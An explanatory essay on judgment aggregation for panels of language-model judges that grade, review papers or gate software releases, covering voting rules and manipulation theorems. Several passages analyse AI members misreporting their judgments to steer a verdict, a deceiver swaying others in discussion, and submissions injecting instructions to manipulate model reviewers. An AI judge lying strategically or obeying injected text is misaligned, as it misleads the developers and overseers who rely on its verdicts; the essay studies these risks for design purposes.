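# How agenda setters and strategic members can steer the verdicts of AI committees

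## AI committees, agendas and rules for combining judgments

An AI committee, or panel, is a group of language models that judge the same case separately, together with a procedure that combines their judgments into one verdict. Companies and researchers use such committees to grade the output of other models, screen scientific papers and check software before release. An orchestrator, which may be a program, another model or a person, sets up the committee by picking its members and questions and deciding the order and wording of the questions.

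A committee's verdict depends on its members' opinions of the case, the orchestrator's choices, and whether each member reports the judgment it actually reached. Understanding how much the orchestrator or a member can steer the verdict requires some judgment aggregation, the theory of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. The theory grew out of legal scholarship on courts, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since extended it to groups of any kind.

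The usual case for asking several models instead of one rests on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the accuracy of the majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is worth roughly two independent votes. A panel can still beat its best member. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam questions, cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

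### Committees in use

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of three AI models that screened papers for Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 at which AI systems were the main authors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6 under identical instructions. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48 papers after considering both the AI and human reviews. The models used the scale very differently, with average scores of 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging the three scores does not correct for these differences, so a paper with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others reaches exactly 4.0 and advances.

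*GPBam* also uses three judges, from three developers, but takes their median score, which would give the same paper a 3. A median of three reaches a pass mark exactly when at least two judges score the work at or above it. A median with a pass mark is therefore a majority vote on whether the work passes, while an average gives extra weight to judges who give extreme scores.

Other panels vote on individual items rather than the overall question. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots relay the positions of political parties in the 2025 German and Dutch national elections, using three smaller models as judges. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it added unsupported claims or praised the party's stance. Rules fixed in advance turned each answer into a pass or a fail, two votes out of three decided each item,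 and the overall scores were calculated from those results.

Software review is where an AI committee comes closest to deciding what gets through. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system the company has run on tens of thousands of internal merge requests (proposals to add a change to shared code). Up to seven specialised model reviewers examine a change for security, performance, code quality and the like, and rate each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinator model launches the reviewers, merges duplicate findings, drops those it considers speculative or false, and applies a rubric under which any critical item blocks the change and a lone warning does not. Each specialist is more or less alone on its subject, and the coordinator decides which findings count towards the verdict, so it has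 much more discretion than it would if it only counted votes. A human reviewer can still force an approval by commenting "break glass", whatever the models found.

### Three models and one release

Suppose Models 1, 2 and 3 decide whether to release a software change. All three agree that the committee should release the change (c) exactly when it works (a) and is safe (b), but they disagree about the change itself.

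| | a: it works | b: it is safe | c: release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's judgments are consistent. Model 2 finds the change unsafe and Model 3 finds it broken, so both oppose the release. When the committee decides each question by majority, it accepts that the change works, accepts that it is safe, and refuses the release, each by two votes to one. Together, these results contradict the standard that all three members share.

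Models 1 and 2 form the majority for a, and Models 1 and 3 form the majority for b, so only Model 1 accepts both. Column-by-column counting records the size of each majority but not its members. A larger panel does not fix this. If five of nine members accept a and five accept b, with only one member in both groups, eight of the nine oppose the release even though each condition has majority support. More conditions make the problem worse. If a release must meet three conditions and each of three members rejects a different one, every condition passes by two to one, but all three members oppose the release.

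Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation*, reproduce a case used by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds both, one finds only the contract and one finds only the breach. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on each of the two findings and then applies the law. Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox and conceded that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" when it arises.

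The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem is not specific to courts and named the general version the discursive dilemma. Majority votes on connected propositions can produce an inconsistent collective judgment even when every member is consistent. Christian List and Pettit then added the legal rule itself to the matters on which the judges vote. This turned what Kornhauser and Sager had described as a conflict between two ways of counting votes into a case where the group accepts a set of propositions that cannot all be true.

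Members may also disagree about the rule connecting premise to conclusion. In Grossi and Pigozzi's example, three members judge three propositions: emissions cause warming; if emissions cause warming, we should cut them; and we should cut emissions. One member accepts all three, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. Majorities therefore accept the first two propositions but reject the third, which follows from them.

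The version most familiar to theorists is an example from Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Dietrich and List (2007) use in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*. A committee must grant tenure if and only if a candidate is good at both teaching and research. Its three members give the same yeses and noes as the three models above.

### Agendas and judgment sets

The agenda is the set of propositions, and their negations, on which the committee gives judgments. The release agenda has six propositions: a, not-a, b, not-b, c and not-c. Each proposition and its negation form one issue, so there are three issues. The standard that links c to a and b could be a fourth issue, as in List and Pettit's treatment. It can also be a constraint that every acceptable verdict must respect, with no vote on the standard itself. This is simpler when all the members already accept the standard.

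A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that a member, or the committee, accepts. Model 2's is {a, not-b, not-c}. A judgment set is consistent if everything in it can be true together, given the constraint, and complete if it includes either the proposition or its negation for every issue. Three issues allow eight complete judgment sets, four of which are consistent under the release standard: {a, b, c}, {a, not-b, not-c}, {not-a, b, not-c} and {not-a, not-b, not-c}. The majority's set, {a, b, not-c}, is complete but inconsistent.

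A profile is the list of all members' judgment sets, here the rows for the three models. An aggregation rule is a function that turns each profile into a collective judgment set. Theorists usually require a rule to work for every possible profile of consistent and complete judgment sets, because no one can guarantee in advance that difficult profiles won't occur. This requirement is called universal domain.

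This framework does not represent degrees of confidence. A panel that scores papers from 1 to 6 fits it only after a pass mark turns each score into a yes or a no.

### Five rules

Under majority voting on each proposition, a committee accepts a proposition when more members accept it than reject it. A tie can leave an issue open if the number of members is even, but an odd number always gives a complete result. The release table is the standard proof that a complete result can still be inconsistent.

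Under premise-based voting, the committee votes only on the reasons and derives the conclusion from them. Both a and b pass by two to one, so the release is approved, although two of the three models oppose it. Under conclusion-based voting, the committee votes only on c, and the release fails by two to one. The committee then has no collective view on whether the change works or is safe, so its judgment set is consistent but incomplete.

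Dietrich and List connect premise-based voting with deliberative democracy, in which a group decides on its reasons together and lets them determine the outcome. Conclusion-based voting suits a thinner idea of agreement, in which members need only agree on what to do and may keep their reasons to themselves. When premise-based voting blocks a software release, the developer learns which condition failed, but conclusion-based voting gives only the verdict.

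Evaluators face this choice too, perhaps without noticing it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a 60-question science test on which a majority of three model judges must find an answer complete and free of claims that contradict the record. The verdict therefore rests on two premises. If each judge casts one vote on the whole answer, the panel uses conclusion-based voting. If the panel settled completeness and contradiction by separate majorities, it would use premise-based voting, and an answer with the same pattern of votes as in the release table would pass instead of failing.

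A quota rule accepts a proposition when at least q members accept it. Majority voting sets q to the smallest whole number above half the membership, such as two of three or five of nine. Unanimity sets q to the number of members. High quotas appeal to designers who worry more about wrongly accepting a proposition than wrongly rejecting one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines committees that accept a piece of generated SQL, the standard language for querying databases, only when every judge accepts it. The quota can also differ between issues, for instance two votes of three for "it works" and all three for "it is safe".

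In the release table, no proposition or negation has three votes, so unanimity returns an empty judgment set and the committee needs a default. If it rejects every proposition that misses the quota, the result is {not-a, not-b, not-c}, which is consistent. When a conclusion is true exactly if all its premises are, unanimity with this default never produces the discursive dilemma, because if all members accept a and b, they must all accept c, and vice versa. However, any single member can stop any release.

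In *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, de Haan (2016) defines the Kemeny rule, which selects the consistent and complete judgment set with the fewest total disagreements with the members' judgment sets. The total is the number of issues on which the set differs from each member's, added up across all members.

| Candidate verdict | Disagreements with Model 1 | With Model 2 | With Model 3 | Total |
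|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {a, not-b, not-c} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {not-a, b, not-c} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {not-a, not-b, not-c} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The inconsistent majority verdict would have had only three disagreements, one with each member, but the Kemeny rule excludes inconsistent verdicts. Whenever an odd-sized committee's majority verdict is consistent, the rule returns it, because siding with the majority on each issue minimizes the total number of disagreements. In the release example, the rule returns a three-way tie between the members' own judgment sets, one of which releases the change while the other two block it. Somebody therefore has to write a tie-break into the procedure beforehand, and with this profile the tie-break determines whether the change is released.

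### Who can move the verdict

De Haan distinguishes three kinds of interference with a group's judgment. In manipulation, a member reports an insincere judgment. In bribery, an outsider dictates the judgments of some members. In control, an outsider changes the set of issues without changing the members' opinions. AI committees need a somewhat finer division because the orchestrator holds several powers that work in different ways.

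The orchestrator can steer the verdict by choosing the questions. With the three models' opinions fixed, the committee releases the change if asked about a and b, but refuses it if asked only about c. This choice need not be underhand. Peters and colleagues had to settle on some list of sub-questions, and theirs has thirteen, several of which apply only under particular test conditions. The order of the questions can also change the verdict when earlier results bind later ones. A committee that must stand by its earlier decisions will release the change if it begins with a and b, and refuse it if it begins with c.

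The orchestrator also chooses the judges and decides who judges what. Cloudflare sends a change of at most ten lines to the coordinator and one general reviewer, and calls in all the specialists when a change is large or touches files whose paths suggest security. A security specialist therefore sees a very short change only if its file paths suggest security. Cloudflare reasonably does not want to pay for seven reviewers to check a typo, but anyone who can influence how changes are sorted can influence the verdict.

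The wording of a prompt can affect the opinions themselves. Cloudflare instructs its security reviewer to report only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and to leave out theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Under a stricter prompt, the same model might well answer no to b where it now answers yes. The orchestrator shares this influence with whoever wrote the material under review, because that material also enters the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues caught and rejected two submissions that tried to manipulate the model reviewers, a tactic similar to de Haan's bribery but without the payment. Cloudflare removes its prompt's section tags from developers' text so that nobody can use them to insert instructions.

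Each member controls its own vote and needs no access to the configuration to cast it. Model 2 opposes the release, but under premise-based voting its honest yes to a is one of the two votes that get a accepted and the release approved.

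## When a member can gain by misreporting

Suppose the release committee uses premise-based voting. It votes on whether the change works (a) and whether it is safe (b), and releases the change (c) if both pass. Model 3 believes the change is safe but does not work, so it opposes the release. If it votes honestly, Models 1 and 2 outvote it on a, and its yes on b gives b the second vote it needs to pass. If Model 3 instead votes no on b, against its own judgment, the committee finds the change unsafe and blocks the release, which is the decision Model 3 thought correct.

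A member is pivotal on a question when its vote decides the result, given the other votes. Model 3 is pivotal on b. Model 2 is pivotal on a, so it can block the release in the same way, by reporting that the change doesn't work.

| Reports | Result on a | Result on b | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes |
| Model 3 reports no on b | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | no |
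| Model 2 reports no on a | no, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no |
| Both misreport | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | no |

Larger committees have the same weakness when margins are thin. In the nine-member committee described earlier, where each condition passes by five votes to four, any of the eight opponents can block the release alone. If each condition had six votes, no single member could block it.

Under conclusion-based voting, Model 3 cannot gain by misreporting its view on b, because the committee counts only the votes on c. It already votes no on c, and switching to yes could only help the release it opposes. Model 1 loses the vote but cannot gain by misreporting either, because it could only switch its vote from yes to no.

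Lies of this kind can only block a release. A member that thinks the release is correct must, by the shared standard, accept both conditions, and lying can't add to the support it gives by honestly voting yes on both. When one reason is enough, misreporting favors a yes verdict instead. If a committee must call in a human whenever a change touches security code or breaks an interface, a member convinced of only one of these can claim both, and its false vote may give the other claim the majority it lacked.

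### Which rules leave an opening

Dietrich and List define manipulability without reference to what members want. A rule is manipulable at a profile, by a particular member on a particular proposition, if the collective judgment on the proposition differs from the member's own when everyone reports honestly, but would match it if that member alone submitted some other admissible judgment set. A member can therefore lie about one proposition to change the verdict on another. At the release profile, for example, Model 3 truly holds {not-a, b, not-c} and can change the committee's verdict to not-c by submitting {not-a, not-b, not-c}.

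Their Theorem 1 shows that, under universal domain, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the collective judgment on each proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition. It is monotonic if extra support for a proposition never turns its acceptance into rejection.

One direction is easy to see. Suppose a rule satisfies independence and monotonicity, and the committee's result on some proposition p goes against a member. If the member's false report leaves its vote on p unchanged, the same members accept p as before, and by independence the result stands. If the false report changes its vote on p, the member joins the winning side, which still wins by monotonicity. The member therefore cannot reverse the result on p by misreporting.

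Conversely, suppose a rule is not monotonic. Then there is a case in which the committee accepts p while some member rejects it, but would reject p if that member accepted it. A member that sincerely rejects p can then get it rejected by voting for it. For example, an orchestrator might approve a release when two of three models vote yes but refuse it when all three do, because unanimity could mean that the models share the same mistakes. If two models vote yes, the lone opponent can block the release by voting yes too.

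Now suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which exactly the same members accept p, but the committee's results on p differ. We can change the first profile into the second by replacing one member's judgment set at a time. At some step the result on p flips, even though the member whose set changed takes the same view of p in both sets. The result therefore matches that member's view with one set and differs from it with the other. If the member's true judgments are the set that gives the unwanted result, it can submit the other set and get its way on p. This half of the proof needs universal domain, because the rule must give a result for every intermediate profile.

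Premise-based voting violates independence. In both the honest release profile and a profile where Models 2 and 3 reject everything, only Model 1 accepts c. Yet the committee accepts c in the first profile and rejects it in the second. Changing only Model 2's judgments to reject everything is enough to flip the result, and this change is Model 2's lie from the table above.

The Kemeny rule, which picks the consistent verdict with the fewest disagreements, has the same defect. With honest reports it returns a three-way tie in the release example. If the tie-break favours release, Model 2 can block it by reporting {not-a, not-b, not-c}. The majority verdict then becomes {not-a, b, not-c}, which is consistent, so the rule returns it.

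Majority voting on each proposition is independent and monotonic, so no member can manipulate it. The theorem does not require the collective judgments to be consistent, and in the release example they are not. Conclusion-based voting is also non-manipulable, but it gives no collective view on a or b. For agendas like this one, Dietrich and List prove that under mild conditions only a dictatorship is both non-manipulable and certain to give a complete and consistent verdict.

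### From opportunity to incentive

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if a member has a reason to take it. Here a preference is a ranking of the possible collective judgment sets. A language model's preference could come from just a line in its prompt, such as an instruction to keep risky changes out.

A member may want the committee to reach a verdict that the member believes is false. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming. The government will raise taxes on emissions if and only if the group accepts this proposition, so the owner wants the group to reject it. Even a simple majority vote on this one question gives the owner a reason to lie, although the rule is non-manipulable in the sense just defined. Making the owner dictator wouldn't help, since the owner would announce the false answer. A model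 reviewer that finds a change unsafe, but whose instructions reward it for clearing the queue, is in much the same position.

Strategy-proofness depends on an assumption about preferences. A rule is strategy-proof for a class of preferences if, at every profile, no member with preferences in that class does better by misreporting than by reporting honestly. Under universal domain, this makes honesty a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other report serves the member better, whatever the others report.

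Closeness-respecting preferences connect this to manipulability. One collective judgment set is at least as close to a member's own as another if it agrees with the member on every proposition where the other does. A member's preferences respect closeness if it never ranks the closer set below the other. For example, Model 3's own judgment set is {not-a, b, not-c}. It must rank {not-a, not-b, not-c} at least as high as {a, not-b, not-c}, because the first set matches its own on a and c and the second only on c. But {a, b, c}, the result if Model 3 reports honestly, matches its own set only on b, while {a, not-b, not-c}, the result if it misreports, matches only on c. Neither is closer, so a closeness-respecting member may rank them either way.

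A rule is strategy-proof for closeness-respecting preferences exactly when it is non-manipulable (Theorem 4). If a rule is manipulable on some proposition, a member that cares only about that proposition has closeness-respecting preferences and can gain by lying. If a rule is non-manipulable, lying never brings the verdict into agreement with a member's own judgment on a proposition where it would otherwise have differed, so the honest result is always at least as close to that member's judgments. The equivalence also holds for any part of the agenda, which allows for members that care only about some of the issues.

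A narrower class of preferences makes lying less attractive. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, measure a member's dissatisfaction by the number of issues on which the committee differs from it. By this count, Model 3 gains nothing by lying, because the committee agrees with it on one issue out of three whether or not it lies. The same is true whenever a single conclusion requires every premise. To make the committee reject the conclusion, a member must also make it reject at least one premise the member accepts, so the member loses at least as many agreements as it gains.

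That protection disappears once a premise supports several conclusions. Suppose the committee must also decide whether to copy the change into an older version of the software, which it may do if the change is safe and compatible with that version. Model 3 thinks it is incompatible, but the other two disagree. By falsely reporting that the change is unsafe, Model 3 blocks both the release and the copy, and it agrees with the committee on two of the five questions instead of one.

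Dokow and Falik (2012), in *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations*, sort such cases by what the liar gains and loses. A partial manipulation wins the liar at least one issue, whatever it loses elsewhere. A Hamming manipulation increases the number of issues on which the committee agrees with the liar. A full manipulation wins at least one issue and loses none. Model 3's original lie is only a partial manipulation, while its lie in the five-issue case is a Hamming manipulation. Dietrich and List guard against all three kinds. That standard is demanding for a committee whose members care about every issue equally, but sensible if some of them care mostly about the verdict.

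Members whose goal is for the committee to agree with them on as many issues as possible can still gain by lying together. If Model 2 reports that the change doesn't work and Model 3 reports that it is unsafe, the committee's judgment set is {not-a, not-b, not-c}, which matches each model's true judgments on two issues instead of one. However, neither has much reason to go through with this plan. If Model 2 lies and Model 3 votes honestly, the committee adopts exactly Model 3's judgments.

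### Caring about the verdict or the reasons

Dietrich and List consider two kinds of member. An outcome-oriented member cares only whether the committee agrees with it on the conclusion, while a reason-oriented member cares only about agreement on the premises. When Model 3 misreports b, it gains agreement on c and loses it on b, so it is better off if it is outcome-oriented and worse off if it is reason-oriented.

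Their Proposition 1 generalises the second half of this. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members, because on the premises alone it is majority voting, which is independent and monotonic. It is not strategy-proof for outcome-oriented members, whereas conclusion-based voting is strategy-proof for both groups.

Advocates of deliberative democracy, who tend to favour premise-based voting, often expect deliberation to make people reason-oriented, while economists usually assume that people care about outcomes. Which assumption fits is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between committees. Members have some cause to care about the reasons when the findings will be used later, for instance as precedents. A model told only to judge security looks closer to the reason-oriented kind than one told to keep bad releases out, even if both examine the same code.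 There is some evidence on whether language models act on such motives. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly reported truthfully under strategy-proof rules but sometimes gained by misreporting under another rule. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) found that stronger models could report strategically but showed no propensity to do so unprompted.

If all the members are outcome-oriented, premise-based voting loses its distinctive character. Each member has a simple weakly dominant strategy: accept every premise if it accepts the conclusion, and reject every premise if it rejects the conclusion. A member that opposes the release can never harm its cause by voting no on both conditions, and it doesn't need to know how the others will vote. In the release example, the reports become:

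| | a: it works | b: it is safe | c, as derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | no (honestly yes) | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | no (honestly yes) | no |
| Majority | no | no | no |

Members now vote on each premise as they would have voted on c, so the release fails two to one, as it does under conclusion-based voting. By Theorem 5, when members are outcome-oriented, for every profile premise-based and conclusion-based voting each have an equilibrium in weakly dominant strategies, and the two equilibria produce the same conclusion.

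The two rules still produce different records. Under conclusion-based voting, the committee takes no position on whether the change works or is safe. Under premise-based voting with strategic members, it declares that the change neither works nor is safe, although for each condition, two of the three models privately believe it holds. Of the four consistent verdicts, this one has the most disagreements with the members' honest judgments. A developer who relied on it would look for two faults, neither of which a majority had found. So an orchestrator that chooses premise-based voting to get useful feedback should worry about strategic members even when the release decision would be the same.

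### Members that all want the right answer

In Dietrich and List's model, a member that cares about the truth treats its own judgment as the truth. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2013) instead study groups whose members all want the correct decision but know their evidence is imperfect. They find that honest voting need not be an equilibrium, even when the group votes only on the conclusion.

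A member that wants the right verdict can still gain by misreporting, because its vote matters only when the others are split so that it decides the outcome, and that split is evidence about the right answer. Suppose five models vote on whether a change is safe, four yes votes are needed to pass it, and each model is independently right 80% of the time. Before anyone looks, safe and unsafe are equally likely. If one model finds the change unsafe, its vote matters only if exactly three of the other four vote yes. If those four are voting honestly, there are then three findings of safe and two of unsafe, so the odds are four to one that the change is safe. The model should therefore vote yes against its own finding, unless it considers a wrong approval more than four times as bad as a wrong refusal.

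The rule in this example is independent and monotonic, so it is non-manipulable by Theorem 1. The model misreports anyway because its goal is a correct committee verdict, and seeing the other votes would have changed its judgment. This argument depends on the models making independent errors. If the three models that voted yes tend to make the same mistakes, their votes are weaker evidence and there is less reason to override an honest no.

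*Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2014) studies which rules make good use of everyone's private information when voters behave strategically. Discussing an earlier version, de Clippel and Eliaz point out that, with two premises, at most one pair of quotas makes honest voting an efficient equilibrium. A designer would have to know precisely how accurate the members are and how harmful errors are, and change the quotas whenever either changed.

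When members share a goal, de Clippel and Eliaz show that, under any supermajority short of unanimity, a group can achieve by voting on the premises whatever it can achieve in a symmetric equilibrium by voting on the conclusion. Members who would have voted yes on the conclusion submit a set of premises that supports it, and the rest submit one that doesn't, much as in Theorem 5. Voting on the premises sometimes does strictly better because it can carry more information, although the advantage generally becomes marginal in large groups with independent opinions. Premise-based voting therefore looks worse if members have private aims and at least as good if they share one. For panels of models, the first thing to establish is whether the members share a goal.

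### Lies, mistakes and persuasion

If Model 3 votes no on b, the vote counts the same whether Model 3 is lying, has made a mistake, or has just been convinced by an argument from Model 2. Only lying is manipulation in Dietrich and List's sense, which requires a member to report a different judgment from the one it holds. The votes alone cannot show whether a member has done this.

One way to detect misreporting is to fix the member's preferences in advance. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that gives a model a ranking of candidates to treat as its own, the voting rule and everyone else's ballots. A program then works out the result of every ballot the model could cast. This separates sincere votes from misreports that gain something, misreports that miss an available gain, misreports when no gain was possible,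 and invalid ballots. The paper describes the design and calibration baselines but reports no results for actual models.

The same approach works on the release committee under premise-based voting. Models 1 and 2 both vote yes on a, so the change passes that condition whatever Model 3 reports, and the release depends only on b. Model 3's honest ballot, no on a and yes on b, lets the release through. If Model 3 is outcome-oriented, it gains by voting no on b, whichever way it votes on a, because that blocks the release. Voting yes on both conditions is also a misreport, but it gains nothing because the release still goes through. Model 1 gets the release by voting honestly, so it has nothing to gain by misreporting.

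Honest error and deliberate misreporting call for different remedies. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families and still made many of the same mistakes, though there was no suggestion that any of them had an aim of its own. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a hypothetical panel of independent judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for models whose errors are independent. With two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time should count more than five times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. These weights reward past accuracy, so a model that had earned a large one honestly would keep it when it chose to lie.

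Persuasion changes members' actual judgments. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one model consults several others before deciding, and a mistaken consensus among them can override what it had correctly worked out. Its final answer is then wrong but sincere. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing honest discussions with ones that include a deceiver. It excludes the deceiver's own vote, so any change in the result must come through the other members' votes.

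Non-manipulability offers no protection here, because it concerns only what a member can achieve with its own ballot while the others stay fixed. If Model 2 wrongly convinces Model 1 during discussion that the change is unsafe, Model 1 will honestly vote no on b and on c, and the release will fail under either procedure. Dietrich and List left strategic behavior in such deliberation to later work.

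## Why almost no rule is strategy-proof, and what can be given up

Majority voting on each proposition is safe from manipulation, but its verdicts can contradict each other. Premise-based voting always gives consistent verdicts, but Model 3 can manipulate it by falsely reporting that the change is unsafe. Theorem 2 of Dietrich and List shows that problems like these extend well beyond these two rules. For a large class of agendas, any rule that meets four fairly modest conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that the committee always adopts the judgment set of one particular member.

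Two of the conditions, universal domain and non-manipulability, are already familiar. The other two are as follows.

- Collective rationality: the committee's judgment set is always consistent and complete.
- Responsiveness: for every proposition that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction, the committee accepts it at some profile and does not accept it at another, so no question has a foregone answer.

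The class consists of the path-connected agendas. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, together with some other propositions from the agenda, implies the second. Those other propositions must not by themselves rule out the first or imply the second. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including from a proposition to its own negation.

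Suppose the release committee also votes on its own standard, r, that the change should be released (c) exactly when it works (a) and is safe (b). Given b and r, a forces c. Given b and not-r, c forces not-a, because a, b and c together would make r true. The two steps lead from a to not-a. They rest on opposite assumptions about r, which the definition allows.

The condition is a variant of total blockedness, which Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe introduced in 2002. Dietrich and List acknowledge that for the usual kinds of logic their theorem also follows from Nehring and Puppe's work on independent and monotonic rules, which implies that the agenda condition cannot be weakened further.

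### Why only a dictator is left

The proof begins with Theorem 1, which shows that a non-manipulable rule must be independent and monotonic. Independence means that the committee's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it. A group is winning for a proposition if the committee accepts the proposition whenever exactly that group does. By monotonicity, a winning group is still winning when more members join it. The whole committee is therefore winning for every proposition, because responsiveness guarantees that some profile leads the committee to accept it, and the committee still accepts it as the remaining members switch to accepting it one at a time.

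The links between propositions then make the same groups win on every proposition. Suppose a group wins on a. Its members accept a, b, c and r, while everyone else accepts b and r but rejects a and c. The committee accepts a because the group wins on it, and b and r because everyone accepts them, so it must accept c to stay consistent. Only the group accepts c, so the group wins on c as well. The same argument applies at each link in a chain, and on a path-connected agenda the chains reach every proposition and its negation. Since the committee must also accept exactly one of p and not-p, either a group wins or the members outside it do, but not both.

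For the last step, suppose Models 1 and 2 win together, and so do Models 1 and 3, but Model 1 does not win alone. Then the other members, Models 2 and 3, win together. Given the judgments in the release table, the committee accepts a on the votes of Models 1 and 2, b on those of Models 1 and 3, not-c on those of Models 2 and 3, and r unanimously. These verdicts are inconsistent, so Model 1 must win alone.

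The same construction works in a committee of any size, so whenever two groups win, the members they share also win. Repeatedly taking these overlaps gives a smallest winning group, which cannot be empty. Anyone in it belongs to every winning group, so the committee never accepts a proposition that this member rejects. Since the committee must accept either a proposition or its negation, it agrees with this member on every proposition.

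Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known result of this kind, for elections, in the 1970s. If voters may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule always names a single winner, then only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. Dietrich and List describe their theorem as the counterpart for judgments, but an election rule turns voters' rankings into a winner, whereas their rules turn members' judgment sets into a collective judgment set. When they encode rankings as judgments of the form "x is better than y", their theorem covers rules that return a complete collective ranking, not rules that pick a winner. Theorem 2 is also a claim about incentives only if the preferences members may have include all the closeness-respecting ones. Neither theorem rules out majority voting on a single yes-or-no question, which is strategy-proof for members who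 want the answer they voted for.

Eckert and Herzberg (2009), in *It all depends on independence*, look for a common source of this result and Kenneth Arrow's older theorem on combining rankings. They start from the seemingly harmless requirement that if the committee rejects a proposition at one profile and accepts it at another, some member must have switched from rejecting it to accepting it. They prove that this requirement is equivalent to independence and monotonicity together, so anyone who accepts it has accepted most of the assumptions behind the impossibility result.

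### A committee that does not vote on its standard

The release example has a conjunctive agenda, in which a conclusion holds exactly when all its premises do. Whether such an agenda is path-connected depends on whether members vote on the rule linking the premises to the conclusion. Dietrich and List (2007) put the rule "c if and only if a and b" to a vote, so members may reject it, and they count conjunctive agendas as path-connected. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, define c as "a and b", so members cannot reject the rule, and they state that conjunctive agendas are not path-connected.

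With the standard fixed, the only contradictions, apart from accepting a proposition and its negation, are accepting c with not-a, c with not-b, or a and b with not-c. None of these combinations contains two negations, so rejecting one proposition never forces us to accept another, whatever else we assume. Accepting one can force us to reject another. For example, once the committee has refused the release, accepting "it works" forces it to reject "it is safe". (Terzopoulou and Endriss say the missing direction is from acceptance to rejection, but by their definition it is from rejection to acceptance.) No chain leads from not-a to a, so the agenda is not path-connected and Theorem 2 does not apply.

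Unanimity with "no" as the default meets all four conditions here without a dictator. Under this rule, the committee accepts each of a, b and c only if every member accepts it. The rule is complete and never produces the discursive dilemma, and no member can manipulate it. If the verdict differs from a member's judgment on some issue, that member voted yes and somebody else voted no. The member has already voted for the verdict it wants and can't change anyone else's vote.

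The rule can give inconsistent verdicts if the committee also votes on the standard. Suppose one member accepts everything, while another accepts a and b but rejects both the standard and the release, c. If one vote is enough to keep the standard, the committee accepts a, b and the standard but rejects c, which contradicts the standard. Requiring every vote for the standard too prevents this, but creates an inconsistency in another case. If one member rejects a, b and c and another rejects the standard, the committee rejects all four, although the standard is automatically true when a, b and c are all false.

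The term "unanimity rule" has two meanings. Dietrich and List use it for an incomplete rule, which leaves an issue open unless everyone agrees. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, use it for the complete version, in which the verdict is "no" unless everyone says yes. They prove that on the agenda {a, b, a and b}, the only rules that are independent, monotonic and able to produce every consistent verdict are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a fixed group decides, each of its members can veto any of the three propositions, and the committee ignores everyone else. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, and an oligarchy that includes everyone is the unanimity rule, the only one of these rules that treats all members alike.

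We can see from a short calculation why no lower threshold works. Suppose a committee of n members accepts a, b and c when they receive at least q(a), q(b) and q(c) votes, respectively.

- Suppose only q(c) members accept c, and nobody else accepts a. The committee accepts c, so it must accept a, which means that q(a) is at most q(c). The same goes for q(b).
- Now suppose that q(a) members accept a and q(b) accept b, with as little overlap as possible. Only q(a) + q(b) − n members accept both, and hence c. The committee accepts a and b, so it must accept c, which means that q(c) is at most q(a) + q(b) − n.

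Putting these together, q(b) must be at least n. By symmetry so must q(a), and then q(c) must be too.

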